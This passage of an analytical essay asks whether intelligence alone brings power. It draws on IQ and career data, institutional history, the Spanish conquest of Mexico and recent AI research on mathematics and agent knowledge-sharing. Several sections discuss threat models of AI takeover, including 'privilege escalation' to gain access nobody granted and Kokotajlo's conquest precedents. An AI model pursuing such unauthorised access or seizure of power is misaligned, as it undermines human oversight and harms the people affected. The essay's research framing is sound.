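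Kremer's argument works better for the world than for individual countries. China had far more people than Britain in 1750, but the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. Kremer can reply that ideas cross borders, so a country's own population matters less than the number of people whose ideas reach it. That is reasonable, but then something other than population size must determine which country first uses shared ideas to build factories and gunboats.

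### Size, contact and variety

Population size probably matters most for skills that are hard to learn and for groups with nobody else to learn from. Evidence from the Pacific islands and the experiments supports this, while the mixed results for foragers suggest that climate or the need for particular tools can easily outweigh the effect. The effect is also modest if a population ten times as large typically has twice as many kinds of tool.

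Contact with other groups can make up for a small population. Henrich describes two neighbouring island groups in the Pacific, the Torres and Banks Islands, that had both lost the skill of building seaworthy canoes. The Torres islanders still had only flimsy bamboo rafts in the early twentieth century. People on the largest of the Banks Islands had begun to build canoes again by the mid-nineteenth century, though crude ones. The record is thin, but it shows why a small society needs others from whom it can relearn lost skills. The evidence that variety helps is even thinner and comes mostly from games and models. It supports some separation between groups, as long as they meet often enough to share what they find.

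Individual ability still matters, because a large population can't make up for very poor learning. In Henrich's formula, a skill with an *a*/*b* of 20 would need about 270 million learners, far more than the number of people alive when farming began. Anything that makes learners better at copying, including intelligence, greatly reduces the number needed.

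## Do the cleverest people rule, and what do institutions add?

A country can gain a lot of power from its inventors even if they gain little themselves. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had enough people like him to help it build a global empire. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tells Trevithick's story in his May 2026 essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*.

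Patel argues that the most powerful people aren't the best abstract thinkers. Physicists don't run the world, and he suspects extreme power has even less to do with this kind of intelligence than with height. He thinks power comes mostly from having enough authority and trust that many people will work with you. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the American government as legitimate, and that government gives its president a great deal of authority. Patel thinks strategy games have misled us about this. In Go, both players start with an empty board, so the better thinker usually wins, but a president starts with authority that a physicist doesn't have.

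### How clever are the people at the top?

Sweden has some of the best data, because its army used to test nearly every man at 18 or 19 and researchers can match the scores to later careers. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses records on about 50,000 elected politicians, with test scores for the men born between 1951 and 1980. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and members of parliament 0.84. A standard deviation is 15 points on the usual IQ scale, so the average member of parliament would have an IQ of about 113 and outscore roughly four men in five. Family background explains only part of this, because elected politicians also outscored their own brothers, by a gap 70% as large as the one between them and the population.

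But the cleverest professions weren't the ones in charge. Doctors had the highest scores, followed by academic economists and political scientists. These academics had some of the lowest leadership scores, which are psychologists' ratings of traits such as persistence and emotional stability. Mayors scored lower than members of parliament, even though Swedes commonly see mayors as more influential.

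Business looks similar. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the army's data on 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran companies. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability and the top 5% on a combined measure of cognitive ability, personality and height. But for every man who headed a large company, more than a hundred other managers scored above that median on the combined measure and didn't get such a job in the study's seven years. Personality was the best predictor of who became a chief executive, followed by cognitive ability and then height. So Patel's guess about height doesn't hold for Swedish business, though he had much more extreme power in mind.

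Researchers disagree about whether the highest earners are cleverer than the people just below them. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, found that among 59,000 Swedish men, ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at one standard deviation above average. The top 1% scored slightly worse than the group below them. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, looked for the same plateau in Finland but found that ability rose faster and faster towards the top. He called the difference a mystery. A later paper by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), used data on over 350,000 men from each of Finland and Norway and found the same steep rise in both. But even in Finland, the average score of the top 1% of earners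 was only at the 80th percentile.

Across the whole range of incomes, the link between intelligence and income is moderate. A Macmillan psychology textbook shows data from the researcher Jay Zagorsky, who followed 7,403 Americans for 25 years. Their intelligence scores had a correlation of 0.30 with their later income, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that one predicts the other perfectly. The scores therefore account for about 9% (0.30 squared) of the variation in income.

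Zagorsky found no such link with wealth. According to Ohio State University's *You don't have to be smart to be rich, study finds* (2007), people with below-average IQ scores were about as wealthy as higher scorers in similar circumstances. This comparison may understate the effect of intelligence, because intelligence can also improve a person's circumstances, for example by helping them get a better-paid job.

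Intelligence is about as weakly correlated with leadership as with income. *Intelligence and leadership* (2004) combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21, or 0.27 after correcting for samples that covered too narrow a range of people.

Patel is right that the cleverest people don't rule, but intelligence still matters. One reader asked Patel whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. They almost certainly couldn't, and in Finland and Norway the people with the lowest intelligence scores were almost absent from the top earners. Intelligence seems to work partly like an entrance requirement that a great many people meet, though few of them become powerful. But these studies mostly cover men in rich, stable democracies, and nobody has comparable scores for dictators.

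### Does intelligence matter more for nations?

A person's own intelligence may matter less than the intelligence of everyone around them. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with prosperity among nations. By Jones's estimates, each extra IQ point goes with about 1% more pay for a person and about 6% more output per head for a country. A ten-point difference would then go with about 10% more pay, but nearly 80% more output per head.

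Jones thinks the difference arises because intelligent people benefit those around them, for example by saving more and cooperating more. In a 2008 paper, he collected experiments from American universities on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average SAT score.

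The national IQ figures are much less reliable than the Swedish ones. Many come from Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, whose 2002 book had test results for 81 countries and estimated the other 104 from their neighbours. Some of the samples were absurd, such as the one for Equatorial Guinea, which came from children in a Spanish home for the developmentally disabled. Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas reviewed the African studies in 2010 and calculated an average IQ for sub-Saharan Africa more than ten points above Lynn and Vanhanen's.

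Better data wouldn't settle whether higher test scores make countries richer or the reverse, because rich countries have better schools, better food and less childhood disease, all of which raise scores. In many countries, average scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, which is much too fast for genetic change to explain.

Averaging is also likely to make the correlation stronger among nations than among individuals. Luck, illness and family connections make one person's income hard to predict, but they largely cancel out in an average over millions. National scores could therefore predict national income well even if nobody's intelligence helped anyone else. Jones's comparison of 1% with 6% avoids this objection because it measures how much income changes, not how closely the points fit a line. The objection that wealth raises test scores still applies.

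Much of the difference between nations seems to have causes other than intelligence. North and South Korea were one country until 1945, and South Korea's central bank now estimates that income per person is roughly thirty times as high in the South as in the North. The obvious difference between the two countries is in their institutions, and a difference in intelligence between their populations in 1945 is not a plausible explanation for the income gap.

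### Does a small gap tell us anything about a large one?

Humans may be too similar to one another for these correlations to show what a much more intelligent agent could do. Yudkowsky makes this point in *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences), where he writes that people imagine intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein because they only deal socially with other humans. He draws a longer line, on which the idiot and Einstein are close together, with the chimpanzee and the mouse to their left and a lot of empty space to their right.

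This reply is good as far as the statistics go. A correlation depends on how much the people in the sample differ, and on how much everything else differs. On a busy motorway, engine power has little effect on which car arrives first, because traffic and speed limits matter more, but a bicycle would still arrive last and a helicopter first.

However, nobody knows how to measure distances on Yudkowsky's line. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that people use such pictures to argue that AI will pass quickly through the human range, but that it isn't easy to put cognitive performance on a single scale. Einstein and a man who can't do algebra have almost the same brains, but their contributions to physics are enormously far apart. We can say that a tiny difference in intelligence has huge effects on physics, or that the difference in intelligence is itself huge, and both descriptions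 fit the facts. So we can't use the drawing to work out how much power the empty part of the line would bring. We can't work it out from the gap between people and mice either, because people also have hands, culture and institutions.

Another reply is that social skill is intelligence too. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that nerds don't run the world. But it argues that charisma comes from processes in the brain, just as engineering skill does, and the book uses "intelligence" for everything that separates human brains from mouse brains. A reader replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that an AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and run as thousands of cooperating copies.

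It's fair to count social skill as intelligence in the ordinary sense, because working out what will persuade a hostile committee is a hard problem. This answers Patel's point about physicists, but not his point about authority. An outgoing American president loses command of the armed forces at noon on 20 January without becoming any less intelligent or socially skilled.

*Intelligence as privilege escalation*, an online essay, calls this kind of power "keyholder" power. A billionaire can move a fortune because banks respond to his passwords and signature, which would be useless if nobody had set up the accounts. The essay compares him to a king who inherited a magic key, and a clever person to a hacker who gets in without one. On this view, intelligence helps people gain access that nobody meant to give them. The essay predicts that a sufficiently superior intelligence could do this on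 an enormous scale. It also says that probably no individual human has ever gained access so drastically and rapidly, and that doing so may get harder as people put more of the world behind locks.

According to the essay, voters also might not want the cleverest candidate, because it is easier to check that a leader with firm, simple principles will serve their interests than to check that a brilliant schemer will. If so, a reputation for cunning can reduce someone's power even if they really are cunning.

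### What can people do through institutions?

Institutions let people do things together that none of them could do alone. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith describes ten workers who divided pin-making into about eighteen steps and made over 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought an untrained man working alone could hardly have made 20 a day. That is a 240-fold gain per worker, and it didn't require the workers to be any cleverer.

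Larger projects also need investors who will wait years to get their money back. When Dutch merchants founded the East India Company in 1602, investors put in about 6.4 million guilders, and more than 1,100 people subscribed in Amsterdam alone. Few of them could have paid for a fleet by themselves, and most knew nothing about sailing to Java, but by pooling their money they could hire people who knew how.

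The Dutch government let the company build forts, hire soldiers and sign treaties in Asia. This is delegated authority, power that someone has because others accept their right to decide. The company's governor-general could send thousands of men to war because the directors had appointed him and the men accepted the appointment. When a governor-general died, the soldiers obeyed his successor. The company lasted nearly two centuries, until 1799, and each new governor-general inherited its ships, forts and contracts, much as a young net-maker inherits a net design improved over generations.

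A person can use all this without understanding how it works. A new governor-general didn't need to know how to cast a cannon or insure a ship, because his post put him in charge of people who did. Intelligence helped him use the post well, but a more intelligent man without the post commanded no soldiers. This is why Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

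### Why do strangers keep their promises?

Institutions on this scale depend on people keeping agreements with others they hardly know. Two merchants who trade every week have a reason to be honest, because cheating would lose them a customer. At a medieval fair, a merchant might never see his partner again. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), Milgrom, North and Weingast use game theory to explain how judges could keep such merchants honest without the power to seize anyone's goods.

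Suppose an honest deal earns each merchant 10 silver coins. If one cheats, he gets 25 and his victim loses 20. If merchants meet a new partner at every fair and can't check his past, each does better by cheating, so sensible merchants don't trade.

Now there is also a judge, who keeps a list of merchants with unpaid fines. Before each deal, both merchants pay him 1 coin to look up the other's name, and only those who have paid can complain to him later. If one cheats, the judge orders him to pay the victim 20 coins. A cheat can refuse, but then his name goes on the list and nobody will trade with him again.

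A cheat who pays the fine keeps only 5 of his 25 coins, so he would have done better to earn 10 honestly. Whether he pays depends on how much future trade is worth to him. If he always has an 80% chance of coming to another fair, he can expect 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 more fairs. Each is worth 9 coins after the judge's fee, for a total of 36, so he would rather pay 20 than go on the list. If the chance is only 60%, he can expect 1.5 more fairs, worth 13.5 coins. Then he will cheat and refuse to pay, because 25 coins now are worth more than 10 now and 13.5 later.

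Strangers can trade safely if they all check the same record and expect to come back. They don't have to like each other or be especially clever. But the judge who keeps the record gains power over them, because he can threaten to list an honest merchant as a cheat unless he pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that the judge will stay honest only if he stands to lose more in future fees than he can gain from bribes.

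The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie objected in 2012 that the Champagne fairs, the paper's main example, didn't work this way. The region's rulers ran courts there and could use force to carry out the courts' judgments. This weakens the model as history without affecting its logic. It also suggests that merchants may not have relied on reputation alone when they could use a court like this.

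Rules have a similar effect on behaviour in experiments. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had 84 students play a game for 30 rounds. Each round, every student got 20 tokens and could put any number into a common pot. The experimenters added 60% to the pot and divided it equally. If everyone gave all their tokens, each ended up with 32, but a student who gave nothing while the others gave everything ended up with more.

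Before each round, the students chose which of two groups to join. Only one group allowed members to pay to fine each other after seeing what everyone had given. At first, only about a third chose the group with fines. Contributions fell to almost nothing in the group without fines, while members of the other group came to give nearly everything. By the end, more than 90% had joined the group with fines.

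The fines themselves seem to have changed what students did, rather than just attracting the more cooperative ones, because many who had given little without fines gave much more as soon as they switched. But when Benedikt Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities in 2008, players in some of them often fined the people who gave most, and fines then did much less good. An institution that works among students in one country may fail where people use its powers for revenge.

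### Why did the Aztec Empire fall?

The Spanish conquest of Mexico is a good test of these ideas because there is no reason to think the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 600 men. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, probably had more than 100,000 people, and the empire had millions. The city fell in August 1521.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, discusses this case in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), along with the conquest of Peru and Portugal's early conquests around the Indian Ocean. He argues that a small force with better, but not hugely better, technology and cunning than its opponents can sometimes take over a large region quickly. The conquerors knew little about the places they attacked and often fought among themselves. He concludes that a takeover by a small AI is less far-fetched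 than many people think.

Cortés needed an institution before he set out for the Aztec capital. He had left Cuba against the governor's orders, so he had no clear right to command anyone. On the Mexican coast, he got his men to found a town. Its council declared that the governor's authority had lapsed and appointed Cortés captain in the king's name. This legal trick worked because his men and, later, the Spanish crown accepted it.

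In November 1519, Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest and soon took its ruler, Moctezuma, prisoner. The following spring, the governor of Cuba sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited most of its men. While he was away, his deputy massacred people at a religious festival in the capital, and the city rose against the Spaniards.

| Stage | Spaniards | Horses | Local allies with them | Result |
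| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landing, April 1519 | about 600, with sailors | 16 | none | |
| Return to the capital, June 1520 | about 1,300 | nearly 100 | about 2,000 | Defeat |
| Start of the siege, May 1521 | about 900 | 86 | 50,000 or more, later perhaps 200,000 | Victory |

Cortés had more Spaniards and horses in June 1520 than in the final siege, but he lost badly. The Aztecs drove him out of the city at night. Estimates of the Spanish dead range from 150, Cortés's own figure, to over 1,000.

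Better weapons were therefore not enough, though they clearly mattered. Steel swords and armour, crossbows and horses let a few hundred men survive battles against thousands. The historian Camilla Townsend emphasises this technology in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), and also argues that the Aztecs didn't take the Spaniards for gods. During the siege, the Spaniards used 13 small warships to control the lake around Tenochtitlan and help cut off the city's food. But thousands of local porters had to carry the ships to the lake in pieces.

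Smallpox came to Mexico in 1520, probably with Narváez's force, and reached Tenochtitlan that autumn, between Cortés's defeat and his victory. Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, died of it after about 80 days as ruler. Historians often suggest that it killed a quarter or more of the people in central Mexico, but nobody counted the deaths. Most Spaniards had survived the disease as children, but Cortés's allies had no more protection than his enemies, so smallpox alone can't explain why his side won. It did help him politically, because some allied towns asked him to choose successors for rulers who had died.

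Kokotajlo thinks disease can't be the main explanation for such conquests, because it gave the Portuguese no advantage around the Indian Ocean. When readers objected that he was underrating the role of disease in the Americas, he added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. The Portuguese case is a weaker parallel than it looks, because the Portuguese mostly took ports and controlled sea routes rather than conquering a large inland empire.

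Historians such as Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), and Ross Hassig, in *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest*, give the local allies a much larger part. Spaniards made up less than 2% of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztecs had surrounded but never conquered. The Tlaxcalans had fought Cortés before they joined him, and they took him in again after his defeat, when they could easily have destroyed his force. The Aztecs also made rebellion easier by leaving many conquered rulers in place with their own armies. Hassig argues that these leaders used the Spaniards for their own aims as much as Cortés used them.

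Cortés was good at exploiting these divisions, but he depended on what other people knew. He relied on Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke Maya and Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. At first, a Spaniard who had learned Maya after a shipwreck translated her Maya into Spanish. Restall argues that Spanish conquerors routinely sought allies, found interpreters, captured the ruler and used legal formalities to justify their actions. If so, much of Cortés's apparent cunning was knowledge gained on earlier expeditions in the Caribbean.

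Kokotajlo's three cases are also all successes. Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated, led about 300 men with horses and steel weapons into Florida in 1528. He found no ally like Tlaxcala, and only four members of the expedition reached Mexico.

The historians' account changes Kokotajlo's conclusion more than it refutes it. A few hundred Spaniards ended up with an empire, though they didn't overpower it by themselves. They needed enough of an advantage to be useful allies to the many people in the region who already wanted to fight the Aztecs, and smallpox then weakened the defenders. They didn't need greater intelligence, which counts against treating it as the only route to power. The Spaniards' dependence on local people isn't reassuring either, because those people helped willingly and mostly didn't foresee the result.

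Cortés soon lost control of Mexico's government to officials from Spain. Ships and settlers kept arriving, and the new government took over much of the Aztec tribute system, often leaving local nobles to collect the payments. The Tlaxcalans, who had supplied many of the soldiers, won some privileges but remained subjects of the Spanish crown for three centuries.

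## Do AI systems inherit human culture, and can they add to it?

The Spaniards in Mexico knew what to do partly because other Spaniards had done similar things in the Caribbean. An AI system can draw on far more human experience, because its developers train it on a large share of what people have written down. It therefore starts in a very different position from early humans, who had modern brains but very little to learn from.

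### What a model gets from text

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most AI agents, is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and a program adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. If the text is about soaking manioc, a model that has learned something about cyanide will predict better than one that has learned only grammar, so the model can learn such facts without anyone teaching them separately.

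Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about three billion words in 70 years. Reading the whole training text would take more than 3,500 such lifetimes.

Inherited knowledge helps people invent new things as well as copy existing ones. *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (2025) reports an experiment in which people played an innovation game alone or in groups of six. Those who played alone and couldn't use what they already knew about the meanings of things did no better than bots making random choices.

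The inheritance has large gaps, though. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025) points out that culture always passes between minds through something external, such as speech, diagrams or physical demonstrations. A model trained on text gets only what somebody wrote down. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None managed it from published descriptions alone, and those that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one.

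AI systems also often lack local knowledge, such as which sea ice is safe to walk on this week, and the methods that firms and armies keep secret. Developers can fill some of these gaps by training models on video or giving them access to a company's files. The gaps are much smaller in mathematics, where nearly everything that matters is written down, than in metalworking.

### Is a model a library or an inventor?

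*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares these models to print, markets and bureaucracies, and argues that it is a mistake to think of them as intelligent agents. A market price sums up what millions of buyers and sellers know, and people can use it without understanding how the goods are made. In the same way, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on letters written by thousands of earlier job applicants.

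On this view, the summary is useful but loses information, and it is least reliable about things that are rare in the training text or new. People can test their beliefs against the world and revise them, whereas models only generate text and have no conception of truth, so new ideas have to come from people. Farrell and Shalizi repeated in *AI as Social Technology* that seeing large models as self-motivated agents in the making is a "category error".

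Recent mathematics is strong evidence against this view's claim about new ideas. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to a geometric conjecture that had been open since 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Physics World describes a model that solved a problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years. The mathematicians had all started by framing it in terms of probability, but the model took a different route and needed less than a page. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. That question had been open for about 90 years.

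These proofs probably recombine ideas that people had already published, as a defender of the library view could point out. But a spear also recombines a blade, a shaft and glue, and we still say that somebody invented it. The complaint that models have no conception of truth also matters less here, because a program called Lean can check a proof line by line. Few other fields have a test this reliable and easy to run.

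The view is right that these systems depend heavily on other people's work. Anthropic (2026) reported in August that its model Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, but had made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of certain numbers behave as the hypothesis predicts, and Claude used decades of their research to raise this minimum to 67.2%.

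*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that its agents needed about 88 hours to produce the Navier–Stokes proof. But OpenAI started them after hearing rumours that others had solved two famous problems. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on related work, with a lot of help from AI, and had made a breakthrough in August. Buckmaster says OpenAI never told him whether it had trained its model on their drafts. Even without the drafts, a rumour that someone has solved a problem is valuable, because others learn from it that the problem is worth attacking.

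A discovery adds to culture only if others can build on it. Human researchers did this with the proof about the 1946 conjecture, adapting its main technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude completed in November, is much harder to build on. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, says it consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, and that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

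De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and learn from. This is a fair point about what mathematicians want, but culture doesn't require understanding. Soaking manioc removes cyanide, and people did it for centuries without knowing about the cyanide. Mathematicians and AI systems can use the Riemann hypothesis in further proofs even if nobody can follow the argument for it. But reusing a proof's methods, as they did in May, is hard when nobody can follow the proof.

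### How can an AI system pass on what it learns?

A person who learns to make nets has to teach the next person almost from the beginning, whereas developers can copy an AI system's weights exactly, so a copy starts with everything that training put into the original. But weights normally stay fixed while a system is in use, so what an agent learns on a job is only in its context, the text it is currently working from. To pass that on, someone has to give the next agent a note or the full record of the work, or use that record for further training.

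| Channel | Accuracy | Time | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human teaching | Learners miss or change steps | Months or years | Teacher's and learner's time |
| Short written note | Loses whatever the writer left out | Seconds | Very little |
| Full record or shared memory | Exact, but the reader may overlook things | Seconds to minutes | Processing the record again each time |
| Further training | Uneven, and can damage other skills | Hours to weeks | Computing power and good examples |
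| Copied weights | Exact | Minutes to hours | Chips to run the copy |

Copying weights is easy and exact, but it spreads old learning, while new learning usually has to be passed on as text. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured how much is lost in the process, using 56 small game worlds with hidden rules. In one world, an agent had to work out that lamps showed the right settings for two dials. It scored up to five marks in each life, and every new life had a different layout, so only knowledge of the rules was worth passing on. The rules of each world fitted into 300 characters. A fairly weak model reached the goal in 0.6% of its lives without a note of the rules and in 96% with one.

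Liu then compared a chain of eight agents with a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything. Each agent in the chain played one life and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. All six models in the study gained less in the chain than as a single agent, by between 19% and 48%. For most models, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth life.

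The chains accumulated knowledge. With GPT-6.1 Sol, an agent that received nothing averaged 1.96 marks, while the later agents in the chain averaged 3.77 and the single agent averaged 4.41 in its later lives. Scores were still rising at the end, but the share of a world's rules stated correctly in GPT-6.1 Sol's notes levelled off at 50% after the fifth life, up from 30% after the first.

This seems to happen because later agents lose rules as well as discover them. A rule that was right in one note was still right in the next 89% of the time, and a missing rule appeared in the next note 14% of the time. If *p* is the share of the rules that a note contains, the next note will contain about 0.89*p* + 0.14(1 − *p*). The share stops changing when *p* is 0.14/0.25, or 56%, which is close to what Liu observed. The calculation is rough because some rules are harder to find than others, but it shows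 that notes can stop improving while there is still room for more rules.

Liu varied what the agents received in the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most:

| How the agents learned from earlier lives | Average marks out of 5 |
| --- | --- |
| Note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Note of the same length written from the full record | 3.47 |
| Full record, no note | 4.29 |
| One agent that remembered every life | 4.24 |

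Replacing the agent made no difference, so a new agent could use another agent's experience just as effectively as its own. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. If a rule takes several lives to work out, the early agents don't know which observations matter and leave them out, so later agents can't piece the rule together. Developers can largely avoid this problem by keeping the original records, which humans can't do for most of their experience. In an earlier study by Tessler and colleagues, chains of people playing video games did about as well as individuals with unlimited lives, but knowledge was easier to pass on in those games because each successor faced the same situation again.

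### Can models learn what they couldn't invent?

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the know-how copying of chimpanzees and bumblebees. Two agents had to save a sick alien. One could see its symptoms and the other had the instructions for treating it, but each message could have at most 150 characters. Pairs of strong models invented codes, such as "@L12gA" for a long instruction to play a gentle tone near the alien for 12 seconds. They did this only when they could discuss their results between rounds. An older, weaker model, Llama 3.3, never invented a code.

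After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced one member of each pair with a newcomer that hadn't seen these discussions. Newcomers that had watched more of the earlier rounds did better, and some asked their partner what a symbol meant. Llama 3.3 also learned some of the codes that a stronger model had developed, though it did far worse than the stronger newcomers. The newcomers resemble the bees that learned to open a box no bee had opened alone. But the experiment included only one handover, and nobody tested whether the newcomers could improve the code.

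### Do groups of models keep improving?

AI agents that can copy each other don't always do better than agents working alone. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026), ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with different average payoffs. In some groups, agents could see what the others had chosen and earned. When agents using one of the three models copied an option, 93% of the time it was better than any they had found themselves. Yet that model's groups earned 21% less than agents working alone, because everyone settled on the same few options and stopped looking for others. Agents using the other two models earned slightly more in groups, but the difference wasn't clear.

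In a second experiment, groups of five agents wrote and revised instruction files for themselves and could copy one another's. The agents built on each other's work. With one model, 83% of the final files came from a revision that another agent had copied and revised again. But with the same model, all five final files usually descended from a single early idea, compared with nearly five when agents worked alone. At equal cost, the groups did no better than agents working alone. Derex and Boyd found the same danger in fully connected groups of people.

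The problem may be how the agents decide when to copy. When a simple program decided for them, accuracy was similar to solo search, with about three quarters less computation. Similarly, in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), simple statistical search programs found the best region of a map more often by round 5 than language models did by round 15.

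In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) got much better results from sharing. Their coding agents rewrote their own tools and procedures over many rounds. When agents shared their experience, the best one solved 71.0% of the tasks in a standard software test, compared with 56.7% when each line of agents developed separately. The researchers chose which agents to build on for both their performance and their differences from one another, which may have kept the group from settling on one idea too early. They matched the number of agents rather than the total cost, so the result doesn't contradict Jha's. Both groups started at about 20%, but part of their improvement came from a switch to a stronger model two thirds of the way through.

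A large population does little to help AI agents build a culture without lasting records. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, no agent kept its influence for long and no stable consensus formed, and it attributes this to a lack of shared memory. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) explains that the agents encounter the site's content anew in each cycle. In the simulated world of *TerraLingua* (2026), agents had short lives but could leave written objects behind, and later agents built on these to create branching lines of new objects.

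None of these experiments shows open-ended culture among AI systems. Those that scored the agents ran for at most 100 rounds on tasks with a maximum score, so performance had to level off eventually. The experiments do show that models can accumulate knowledge, and that the main obstacles are poor records and too much copying, both of which look easier to fix than the short lives of octopuses.

### Is there a second leap to make?

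If culture made most of the difference between humans and apes, more intelligent machines might not leap ahead of humans the way humans leapt ahead of apes, because humans already have culture. Vinding argues that humans took two steps that nobody can take again. They went from no symbolic language to one in which they could do physics, and from no cumulative technology to technology that keeps improving. An AI system could have better theories than ours, but we could still understand a good deal about it, whereas a chimpanzee understands nothing about physics or parliaments.

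Vinding also doubts that humans are all clustered near the bottom of the scale of ability. In chess, a beginner has a rating of around 300 and the best human has reached 2882, while he cites an estimate of 3600 for perfect play. That would put the best human much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But chess is a poor guide because it has a maximum level of play, and nobody knows of a similar limit in engineering or politics. Vinding acknowledges that chess is only one example. He argues that we shouldn't expect one system to suddenly surpass everyone else, but he doesn't conclude that AI is safe.

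Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Evolution selected the ancestors of chimpanzees for surviving and having offspring, not for building technology or accumulating culture, and an ape that was slightly better at passing on knowledge gained little from it. So there may have been simple changes to an ape's brain that would have made it far better at culture, but selection didn't favor them until conditions changed, and progress then looked sudden.

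AI developers, by contrast, already want systems that are good at science and technology, and people will pay for small improvements, so developers should find the easy changes early. Christiano expects a series of useful but weaker systems before any overwhelmingly powerful one, so he considers the human leap weak evidence that AI will make a sudden one. He still expects very rapid change, and predicts that the world economy will double within four years before it first doubles within one.

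Yudkowsky debated this with Christiano in discussions that MIRI published in 2021. He agrees that weaker systems will come first but doubts that they will matter much, just as the first aeroplanes did little for the economy. He also stresses that abilities can extend far beyond the tasks that produced them. Human brains evolved as our ancestors made hand axes and outwitted one another, and later got people to the Moon. Developers might likewise train a system for one purpose and get a much more general, unintended ability.

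Christiano is right that evolution and AI training select for different things. But language models lend some support to Yudkowsky's answer, since training them to predict text gave them many abilities that nobody had trained separately. Recent mathematics fits parts of both views. Claude made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, before a proof in November. Christiano would expect a weaker result to come first, but this one gave people only about three months' notice.

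Even if Vinding is right that nobody can repeat the first step into culture, a group can dominate others without taking such a step. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and artillery killed around 11,000 of its opponents and lost about 50 men. Both sides had language, metal and cumulative technology, but the Anglo-Egyptian army's technology was far more advanced.

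The lead AI systems could gain over humans depends on how much faster they accumulate knowledge. Suppose human technology becomes twice as good every 20 years. After 20 years, a group that progressed 10% faster would be only 7% ahead, but one that progressed ten times faster would be 512 times ahead. To get that far ahead, the faster group would have to keep its discoveries to itself and make progress without waiting for experiments in the physical world. So far, AI systems mostly add their discoveries to papers and software that people can use too.

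## How much can thinking achieve without experiment?

How long an AI system has to wait for experiments depends on how many it needs and how long each one takes. People disagree about how far greater intelligence can reduce either.

### Can a mind think its way to mastery?

The online post *Limits to Learning* argues that new knowledge comes from trial and error in the world, for machines as much as for people. Even a simple idea is hard to find, because many others look just as good until someone tests them. Einstein, for example, never thought of putting wheels on his suitcase. The engineers who got astronauts to the Moon needed a budget for rockets that failed. An AI trying to take over the world would have no earlier attempts to learn from, so the post predicts that its first attempts would fail conspicuously.

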